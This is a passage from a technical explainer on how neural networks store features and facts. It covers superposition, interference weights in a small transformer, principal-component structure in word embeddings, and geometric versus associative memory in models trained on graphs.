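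Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set of neurons and compute the AND of two inputs from the neurons their sets share. For most inputs, Adler and Shavit instead give each AND its own random set of neurons and route both inputs there. This works well for an input that takes part in few ANDs, such as a rare surname, but an input in many ANDs would activate too many sets. For those inputs, they reuse sets of neurons across ANDs. With a million ANDs in total, they switch methods at about 32 ANDs per input.

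Small networks don't all learn the same design. Adler and colleagues later found separate sets for each AND in networks trained on chosen pairs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that small networks trained on all pairs learned a dense circuit whose weights take only two values, rather than the random sparse circuit.

### Eight athletes and six neurons

Two researchers tested the AND account of memory on a small task. Their network receives a first and last name and must classify whether the pair belongs to one of eight famous athletes. They first built a six-neuron solution by hand.

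The handmade network in effect gives each athlete a three-digit binary code. It has two neurons for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1, and both of an athlete's names feed the three neurons that match the code. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only if it receives both a first and a last name. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, which passes the threshold of 2.5. The codes of Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth differ in one digit, so "Peyton Ruth" activates only two neurons and falls below the threshold. Four athletes share each neuron. Each added digit takes two more neurons and doubles the number of possible codes, so 12 neurons would be enough for 64 athletes.

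The researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same task, and it only partly matched their design. A couple of neurons voted for famous pairs as planned. Others formed twos that voted against wrong pairs by subtraction. This mechanism gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score:

| Names | Sum of scores | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
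| Babe (+1) Ruth (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Famous |
| Peyton (+2) Manning (−2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Famous |
| Peyton (+2) Ruth (−1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not famous |
| Babe (+1) Manning (−2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | Not famous |

On its own, this method needs only two neurons for any number of athletes. The researchers also trained two-neuron networks to use it, though the networks needed some help during training to learn it reliably. The method is still subject to the limit on bits, because every athlete needs a different score. For a million athletes, each score would take about 20 bits.

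The subtraction method also fails when athletes share names. Jordan and Phelps would both need the score that cancels Michael's, and any first name that matched one of them would then match the other. Both neurons also output 0 for every famous pair, so a later layer can't distinguish the athletes or retrieve their sports. A language model that must output "basketball" for one athlete and "swimming" for another needs something closer to the handmade network. Still, the experiment shows that a network can memorise more pairs than it has neurons without the mechanism researchers expected.

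### When training leads to sharing

In a more fully analysed example, which became the subject of a dispute, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons in 2025 to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the architecture, which mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared, even for a network already trained with it.

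Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the corrected task and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. The best alternative without sharing had about 26 times the loss.

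They confirmed the mechanism by moving one input's activations onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second input's. The pattern of neurons therefore identifies the input, much as in the handmade constructions.

The loss matters because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 when errors are squared, but four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. All five exponents above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing. Language models are trained with a different kind of loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct next token, so this result doesn't establish what they learn.

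### Signs of error correction in language models

If language models compute in superposition, we should expect them to correct errors too, because interference would otherwise build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each computing layer in their deep networks. They calculate that a network of width m can then emulate a Boolean circuit about m^1.5 wide, though they only sketch the proof.

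Such a network should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change split between several features, because the split change looks like interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. They changed the residual stream at an early layer and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small changes had little effect. They then measured how large a change had to be to have a substantial effect, along single candidate features, such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two.

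They summarised the results with an exponent p. If only the overall size of the change matters, p is 2. A higher value means that the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions. For directions obtained by comparing prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3. It was smaller but still above 2 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and about 2 for random directions and principal components.

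The effect is small. With a p of 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an evenly split change only has to be about 5% larger than a change along one direction. The evidence is also indirect, because nobody knows the models' true features. Still, it is some evidence against treating principal components as the units of the models' computations.

### Virtual weights and interference weights

Sharing also affects the connections between features. Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream along direction a, and a later component reads the stream with probe b. The dot product b·a is the strength of the direct connection between them. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number.

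When directions overlap, unrelated features also have virtual weights between them. A virtual weight is an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. Identifying the features perfectly would not remove interference weights, because they result from passing many connections through a narrow residual stream.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by reinterpreting the toy model of superposition. The matrix WᵀW describes how much feature directions overlap, but it also contains the virtual weights from each input feature to each output. The network should pass every feature through unchanged, so ideally only the weights from a feature to itself would matter. When they trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts, these useful weights were clearly positive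 in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In that model, one could mostly tell useful weights from interfering ones by their size. The two overlapped in size when Olah and colleagues had a network imitate a more complex set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies a learned method for ranking weights to a toy model of this kind. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the interference was harmful.

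### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on real text and code, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model had one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output using rarely active features, and added a correction term for the transcoder's errors. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

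The model has 16.8 million direct connections from the current token to the next, one for each pair of tokens. It generates them all from two matrices with a combined 2.1 million numbers, so adjusting one connection changes others.

One result of this sharing appears when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", even though the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The prediction is still correct because the model's other paths outweigh this connection.

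Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that connects a source of strength s to a token with predicted probability p, it is

½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p) over the training text.

A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

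A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when that weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. The "utions" weight is harmful because it can only raise the probability of a wrong token.

A weight's size did not reliably predict either measure. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful, but those for a feature that responds to the ends of French words pointed to Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide to helpfulness, since almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful ones.

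The researchers then removed the least effective weights and tested the model on new text:

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, and random guessing would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the virtual weights erased about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing.

Calculating helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much compute, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 40% were harmful and the rest had no effect, although many estimates were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. Interference is common in this model, but training has kept most of it from doing much harm.

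Removing the interference would still leave a large model. Keeping 90% of the total benefit in the sample would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, nearly three times as many weights as the original transformer has. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original, performance dropped sharply. By this measure, sharing weights is more compact than storing each connection separately. The comparison may underestimate sparse storage, though, because the researchers didn't retrain the reduced model.

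The shared form is harder to edit because a virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices. Deleting the connection from "IN" to "utions" doesn't correspond to changing any single stored weight.

These numbers also depend on which units the virtual weights connect. Some of the transcoder's features still responded to several unrelated things, and Turner and colleagues suspect that other units would give a sparser description. These might be groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech, since the model may apply simple rules to such groups.

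## Correlated features and principal-component directions

Theories of superposition often start from features that occur independently of one another. Features of real text do not. An article that mentions December is more likely than average to mention Christmas. These correlations are the basis of an argument that networks store what they learn along directions like principal components. The argument has four premises:

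1. The features of real text are correlated, so a few directions carry much of their joint variation.
2. A narrow linear network trained to reconstruct correlated data projects them onto their top principal components.
3. Training learns the strongest shared directions first.
4. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training, favours solutions of this kind.

Prieto and colleagues counted how often the names of months occur together in Wikipedia articles and found that January occurs more often with February and December than with August. Besides correlation, the argument requires the variance to be concentrated in a few directions. Elhage and colleagues had already tried correlated pairs of features in their 2022 toy model, but every principal component of that data carried substantial variance. Keeping only the top components therefore merged the two features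 in a pair into one point.

### What a narrow linear network learns

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a linear autoencoder, a matrix B compresses the input x to p numbers and a matrix A expands them again, so the output is ABx. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that projecting the data onto their top p principal components gives the smallest possible squared error. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which some small change still reduces the error, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum with higher error. In the earlier example of magazine articles about France and wine, a network with one hidden unit would keep the axis that represents both topics together and lose the axis that distinguishes them.

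The proof also covers networks whose outputs differ from their inputs, a case closer to recalling a fact. In this case, the best network performs an ordinary least-squares regression and then projects the predictions onto their own top principal components. The directions that survive therefore depend on what the network has to output, not only on the principal components of the inputs.

The theorem fixes only the product AB. Multiplying A by any invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Baldi and Hornik expected this invertible matrix to look random after training, and gave this as the reason earlier simulations had found the work spread evenly over the hidden units. So even where the theory applies exactly, a single hidden unit need not correspond to a principal component.

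### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use four living things to show what such directions mean for factual knowledge. The table shows a version of their example with seven properties. Its last column lists the scores the best linear network with two hidden units would give the four items, in the same order.

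| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Scores with two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

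The singular value decomposition of the true values has four directions. One covers what all four items have in common, one contrasts animals with plants, one contrasts the canary with the salmon, and one contrasts the oak with the rose. Their squared singular values are 7, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, the number of ones in the table. The first two directions therefore hold 10/12, or 83%, of the content.

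Keeping only those two replaces each item with the average of the animals or the average of the plants. Shared properties take few directions to store, and they all come out exactly right, but the fact that distinguishes the canary from the salmon is lost. "Flies" scores 0.5 for both, so picking the higher score doesn't show which one flies.

The gap widens with more items. With 50 animals and 50 plants, each with one property of its own, the squared singular values are 151, 51, followed by 98 values of 1. The first two directions still reproduce every shared property perfectly and hold 67% of the content, but "flies" scores 0.02 for the canary and for every other animal. Recovering the distinguishing facts exactly requires the other 98 directions, each of which holds a third of one percent of the content.

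This loss occurs because the decoder is linear. If the decoder has ReLUs, two dimensions are enough for all four items. With coordinates (a, b), the canary can be at (1, 1), the salmon at (1, −1), the oak at (−1, 1) and the rose at (−1, −1). Then "moves" is ReLU(a), "has roots" is ReLU(−a), "flies" is ReLU(a + b − 1) and "swims" is ReLU(a − b − 1). Bark and petals work the same way with the sign of a reversed, and "grows" is always 1. All 28 entries are correct as long as the network receives one item at a time. The first coordinate is the contrast between animals and plants, as in the decomposition. The second separates the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose, so two fine distinctions share one direction. A network can therefore use a principal direction for what its items share and superposition for what distinguishes them.

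### Why the strongest directions come first

In an earlier paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with one hidden layer changes during training. They assumed orthogonal inputs and small initial weights. Under these conditions, each pair of singular directions in the correlations between inputs and outputs grows independently along an S-shaped curve. A pair with singular value s takes a time of about

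(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pair's strength at the start. Ignoring the logarithm, a direction that is twice as strong takes half as long. In the canary example, the network would learn what all four items have in common in about 38% of the time it needs for the finest distinctions, and the contrast between animals and plants in about 58%. If the hidden layer is too narrow for every direction, training ends with the strongest ones.

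The network learns stronger directions first because it has two layers. Each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the size of the other layer's weights, so growth speeds up as the weights get larger, and this happens sooner for stronger directions. A network with a single weight matrix closes the gap between its current and final weights at the same rate in every direction.

One consequence is that a network can come to attribute flight to salmon and later stop doing so:

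| Directions learned so far | "Flies" for the canary | "Flies" for the salmon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| What all items share | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 0 |

Saxe and colleagues call these temporary errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones. They prove that a single-layer network never makes these errors. A network with two hidden units would make the error at the third row permanently.

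Shared structure also has to stand out from noise. Saxe and colleagues derive a condition for learning a category that covers some of the items and some of the features in a large noisy table. They multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by the number of table cells in the category, then divide by the square root of the number of cells in the whole table. If the result is below 1, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category needs about 1,265 cells, so one with 40 items and 40 common features is large enough.

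It is less certain how far "strongest first" extends beyond these networks. In 2013, the three researchers also trained networks with a nonlinearity and saw similar learning curves, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that the exact solutions hold for squared error, orthogonal inputs and sufficiently small initial weights, and that training two-layer networks is generally too complicated to solve. The premise has therefore been established for particular losses and starting points, and real language models are trained with neither squared error nor orthogonal inputs.

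### What weight decay adds

Plaut (2018) reported recovering the individual principal components from a trained linear autoencoder, although in theory, training determines only the subspace they span. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) began with this discrepancy. Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found that Plaut had trained with weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

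They proved that this penalty makes the singular vectors of the decoder the principal components. Many pairs of encoder and decoder have the same product, and the penalty favours the balanced pair, in which one matrix is the transpose of the other. Training can still rotate the hidden layer freely, so each hidden unit may remain a mixture of components.

The penalty also weakens what the network stores. It multiplies each direction by 1 − λ/σ², where σ² is the direction's squared singular value, and removes the direction if σ² is below λ. With λ = 2, a deliberately large value, an autoencoder trained on the table of living things would keep 71% of the first direction and 33% of the second. Even with four hidden units, enough to store the whole table, it would lose the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose, so "flies" would score 0.26 for both animals. Weight decay does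 push linear networks towards principal components, as the argument requires, but it removes the distinguishing facts first.

### Word embeddings learn principal directions

The best evidence for the argument in a real language task comes from word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector so that words which often occur near each other have high dot products. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced its loss with an approximation for which they could solve the training process. The vectors then come from a matrix with one row and one column for each word:

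Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The matrix entry is 1 for words that occur together three times as often as they would by chance, 0 for unrelated words, and −2 for words that never occur together. When training starts from small weights, the model learns the top eigenvectors of this matrix one at a time until it has used all the embedding dimensions. These eigenvectors are the principal components of the finished embeddings.

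Karkada and colleagues checked the approximation on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional vectors. Ordinary word2vec scored 68.0% on a standard set of analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Their simplified version scored 65.1%, and vectors computed directly from M, without training, scored 66.3%. Vectors computed from the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, the matrix that researchers had previously described word2vec as factorising, scored only 8.4%. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs of words that never occur together, so a least-squares fit concentrates on those pairs.

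The top components correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first are names such as Jones and Scott, which are typical of biographies. The second is about government, the third about geography, and the eleventh about warfare. By the hundredth, the closest words include "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", with no obvious common theme.

Even a concept as simple as the difference between "went" and "going" is spread over a handful of strong components, many of them related to history or change over time. As Karkada and colleagues allowed more components, the part that such differences have in common first stood out more from the noise, then less. The analogy "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo" can still succeed despite the added noise, because the competing answers also move further away.

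Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, try to explain why analogies survive even when every pair that forms them, such as king and queen, is removed from the text. In their model, the pattern comes from attributes shared by many words. So part of what looks like a stored association can be an inference from shared structure. This helps with regular relations, but canaries and salmon also share structure, so it may not be enough to tell them apart.

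### Months on a circle

For some groups of words, one can predict the principal components without diagonalising a matrix. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. They proved that when this holds, the principal components of the months are sine and cosine waves around the year. The first two components place the months on a circle, and later pairs add waves of higher frequency and lower variance. The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models.

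In the plane of the first two components, neighbouring months point 30 degrees apart, and months six apart point in opposite directions. No month has its own component. The sine and cosine components have equal variance, so any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane would describe the data equally well.

Historical years form a curve with two ends instead of a circle. A linear probe can read the year from this curve, and each additional principal component lets it do so more precisely. As with the living things, the strong components encode the approximate position and the weak ones add detail.

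The circle persisted in embeddings of moderate width when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year, which leave a strong seasonal pattern in M that doesn't depend on the months' own entries. This is good evidence for the first premise, since the shared directions come from the vocabulary as a whole.

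### When interference helps

Word2vec is linear, so it cannot filter out interference. Prieto and colleagues therefore tested correlated features in the autoencoder from the 2022 toy model, whose output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They call their setting Bag-of-Words Superposition. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words like "the" and "of". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appears in them and a 0 for each that doesn't. The training set has about 1.6 million inputs. As in the original toy model, the researchers know every feature in advance, but the correlations now come from real text.

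When features are correlated, a network can use the interference between them instead of filtering it out. Suppose that "France" and "wine" always appear together, and that the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, each word's reconstruction gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other, so both come out as 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

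More generally, they show that a linear autoencoder with m hidden dimensions reconstructs data perfectly if the data vary along at most m directions. The interference on feature i then equals (1 − |wᵢ|²) times the feature's own value. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so variation outside the top m components remains as error. If "France" appears without "wine", the one-dimensional network reconstructs both words as 0.5, the same mistake it makes with flight and the two animals.

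Constructive interference needs much smaller weights than filtering interference does. A network that filters interference must give each of its d features a direction of length close to 1, so its squared weights sum to about d. For a projection onto m principal components, the sum is exactly m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200, so weight decay strongly favours the projection when the layer is narrow. But the two solutions store different content, and the smaller weights are only worthwhile to the extent that the top components capture what matters.

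### From principal components to opposite pairs

To see when a network switches from one method to the other, Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, like the months of the year. They trained autoencoders of different widths on this data, with and without the ReLU.

| Width | Linear autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Top principal components | Top principal components |
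| 6 to 10 | Top principal components | Pairs of features in opposite directions |
| 12 | A separate direction for each feature | A separate direction for each feature |

Twelve features form six pairs, and six dimensions are the fewest in which all six pairs can be mutually perpendicular. Below that width, the ReLU network relies on constructive interference. Above it, the network can pair up features that rarely occur together and rely on the ReLU instead. A tight bottleneck therefore makes even a nonlinear network resemble principal component analysis, but this resemblance disappears as the bottleneck widens.

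The networks trained on Wikipedia text used both methods at once. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months formed a circle that matched the principal components of the data. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 although none of their directions were orthogonal, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. "Christmas" lay near December, and "summer" near the summer months. When "December" and "Christmas" both appeared, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

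The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could reconstruct almost nothing of the word on its own, but on real text it recovered both "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5. Interference from other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and the negative bias prevented a false positive. However, the network reconstructs such words poorly in unusual contexts.

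But linear superposition covered only a minority of the vocabulary. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its R² was at least 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Presumably neither method recovered the remaining 5,400 or so. Almost nine in ten of the recovered words therefore depended on the ReLU, even though the model's data favour shared directions. Constructive interference may still have helped many of them, as it did with "Beatles".

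Width and weight decay had the predicted effects here too. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters returned when the researchers added weight decay. Groups of words changed at different widths, with the months moving towards separate directions while the Roman numerals from one to ten were still arranged in order. The circles and clusters also appeared in a two-layer transformer that had to track which words had occurred so far in a text.

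A word can have a meaningful position even if the network has not stored the word itself. Prieto and colleagues looked only at words with an R² below 0.3 and found that they still formed sensible clusters. In the narrow, 200-dimensional network, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology occupied separate regions, although the network could reconstruct many of them only partially. It had learned which field a term belonged to but could not reliably tell the term from its neighbours.

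### Circles without correlations

A circle in a network's principal components doesn't prove that correlated inputs produced it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where 0 follows 112, so the numbers form a cycle. Each pair of numbers occurred only once, so no two were correlated, but the embeddings still formed circles. They trained a second network to classify the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass directions. A linear probe fitted to the embeddings of some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

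In both cases, the network's calculation depended on the underlying quantity. On the map task, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. In the same two tests on modular addition, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% and 3%. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because a direction represents a number rather than the presence of something. Related shapes also appear in transformers trained on graphs, where they follow the main eigenvectors of the graph.

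Telling the two causes apart requires checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. It does for months in text, but it can't for cities on the map task because there are no such correlations.

### Orthogonal and ranked by variance

Unlike principal components, feature directions need not be at right angles to each other. Suppose a network represents two independent, equally variable features along directions 60 degrees apart. The first principal component then lies halfway between the two directions and accounts for 75% of the variance, and the second lies along their difference. Neither component matches a feature, even though the features are independent. An m-dimensional space also has at most m principal components, so they cannot match more than m superposed features one to one.

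Components with equal variance aren't unique either. In the canary example, the contrast between canary and salmon has the same variance as the contrast between oak and rose. Any rotation of the two is an equally valid pair of singular directions, including one that contrasts canary and oak with salmon and rose. A method that computes principal components may therefore return a mixture of unrelated distinctions. Such ties are common in a large fact table, which has many small, equally strong directions. This may be one reason why, in the tests by Peng and colleagues, principal components changed far more than sparse features across different collections of text.

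Ranking by variance also puts rare features last. A binary feature that is present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so one that appears in a tenth of inputs has 90,000 times the variance of one that appears in one input in a million. Yet when a text mentions an obscure person, the rare feature for that person may determine the next word. Projecting onto the top principal components would discard that feature, while keeping the more common one that marks the text as a biography.

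## Lookup and geometry: two ways to store facts

The outer-product rule takes the vectors for France and Paris as given and stores the fact in a matrix that maps one to the other. But training usually adjusts the embeddings too, so a network could instead store the fact in the vectors by giving them a high dot product. Researchers call the first method associative memory and the second geometric memory. The difference matters for the principal-component hypothesis because geometric memory, in its simplest form, places everything along a few shared directions.

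### One rail network, stored twice

Suppose a model has to memorise a rail network with a main station, Central, and three lines, Red, Blue and Green. Each line has three stops, numbered outwards from Central. Nine facts describe the network, such as "Red 1 is next to Central" and "Red 3 is next to Red 2".

In an associative memory, the score for answering v when asked about u is

score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)

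where φ(u) is the embedding of station u, and W is the sum of φ(u)φ(v)ᵀ over all pairs of neighbours. The embeddings are arbitrary, as long as they are at right angles or nearly so. If each station has its own axis, W is the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else.

In a geometric memory, there is no matrix in between:

score(u, v) = φ(u)·φ(v)

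The embeddings therefore have to reflect the map. One way to find suitable positions uses the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with each station's number of neighbours. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) describes a method by Belkin and Niyogi that uses the eigenvectors of L as coordinates, which keeps the sum of squared differences between neighbours small. The eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue gives every station the same value, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but the next few vary slowly along the network and capture its overall layout.

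For the rail network, the next two eigenvectors put Central at the origin and the three lines at 120 degrees to one another. The stops on each line are 1, 1.80 and 2.25 units from Central. The table shows both memories' scores for Red 3:

| Candidate | Stops from Red 3 | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.05 |
| Red 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Central | 3 | 0 | 0 |
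| Blue 1 | 4 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Blue 2 | 5 | 0 | −2.02 |
| Blue 3 | 6 | 0 | −2.52 |

The associative memory identifies only Red 3's neighbour, Red 2, and gives Red 1, Blue 1 and Green 1 a score of 0. The geometric scores fall steadily with distance from Red 3, although no fact mentions Red 3 together with any station except Red 2. A passenger at Central who wants to reach Red 3 can therefore compare the geometric scores of Red 1, Blue 1 and Green 1 and go to the one with the highest score.

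But the geometric memory's scores are wrong for some neighbours. Red 1 scores higher with Red 3, which is two stops away (2.25), than with its true neighbours, Red 2 (1.80) and Central (0). Adding more eigenvectors would make neighbours easier to identify. With all of the adjacency matrix's eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, the scores would match the associative ones exactly, but they would no longer show distances.

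### Finding a path from memory

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested whether real networks build such maps. They used a path-star graph, which resembles the rail network but has thousands of paths leading from its root, each ending in a leaf. The models had to memorise the graph in their weights, from two kinds of examples:

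- Edge examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour. They covered every edge in the graph, in both directions.
- Path examples gave a leaf and asked for the whole path from the root to that leaf. They covered 75% of the leaves.

In the test, the models had to produce the paths to the remaining leaves. Their training data included every edge on these paths but no path examples for those leaves.

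The first step away from the root is the hard one. After that, each node has only one onward neighbour, so a model can continue by recalling single edges. To choose the first step by lookup, it would have to trace the path back from the leaf, one edge at a time, without writing out the intermediate steps. Training gives little guidance for this, because a chain of lookups with one wrong link does no better than a guess. The researchers therefore also trained models on the first step alone, together with the edges, so that the rest of the path couldn't provide any hints.

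On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, these models chose the correct first step for as many as 100% of the unseen leaves. With 10,000 paths, guessing would succeed 0.01% of the time. This worked for both transformers and Mamba, an architecture without attention. When the researchers instead listed the edges of a small graph in the prompt, transformers did no better than chance.

The embeddings suggest how the models did it. Each leaf's embedding pointed in a similar direction to that of the first node on its own path, and was less aligned with those of the first nodes on other paths. A model could therefore choose the best-aligned first node, as the passenger does with Red 1. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the training data. They call this preliminary evidence that an associative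 memory can't easily learn the task.

However, the models struggled on these large graphs if the edge examples covered only one direction. On a harder graph whose paths keep branching, accuracy was still above chance but much lower when the test paths came from branches that had not appeared in any path example.

### Why the geometry is puzzling

An associative memory would also fit the edge examples, so something must lead training to produce the map instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four explanations and found evidence against each.

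A similar geometry appeared in models trained only on edges, without the path examples that might have forced the other models to build a map. When the researchers then trained such a model on first steps, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen leaves before getting worse again.

Another possibility is that the network has no room for an associative memory. The researchers tested this on small graphs, including a 15-node cycle, using a simple network with one trainable matrix between its input and output embeddings. The embeddings had 512 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. When the embeddings were frozen, the network stored all the edges in the matrix, so it had room for an associative memory. It still built a map when the embeddings were trainable, even without weight decay or dropout, another common technique that discourages a network from memorising its data.

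The geometry also took longer to learn. It took 100 to 200 training steps, whereas the same network with frozen embeddings could memorise the edges of these small graphs in two.

Data compression during training may not explain the preference for a geometric map either, because the map doesn't seem to be the shorter description of a path-star graph. It could be shorter for a graph with many more edges than nodes, but a path-star graph has almost exactly as many edges as nodes. The researchers estimate that, for d paths of length ℓ, an associative memory needs about log₂(dℓ) bits per node and a compact geometric one needs about log₂d × log₂ℓ. With 10,000 paths of six nodes, that is about 16 bits per node for the associative memory and 34 for the geometric one. These estimates are for particular ways of writing down the embeddings, so a shorter map might exist. The researchers also point out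 that a subtler kind of simplicity could still explain the preference.

The geometry isn't inevitable either. A network trained on the 15-node cycle with initial embeddings 50 times larger and a low learning rate learned a purely associative memory. A higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout each made the result more geometric. So although the geometry can form without weight decay, weight decay can favour it, just as it favours principal components in linear autoencoders.

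### How the slow directions survive

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler model that cannot form an ordinary associative memory. The model is a version of Node2Vec, a method for embedding the nodes of a graph. It has one table of embeddings, V, with a row for each node, and scores a pair of nodes by the dot product of their embeddings. It converts each node's scores into probabilities and learns to predict the node's neighbours, using the same loss as a language model.

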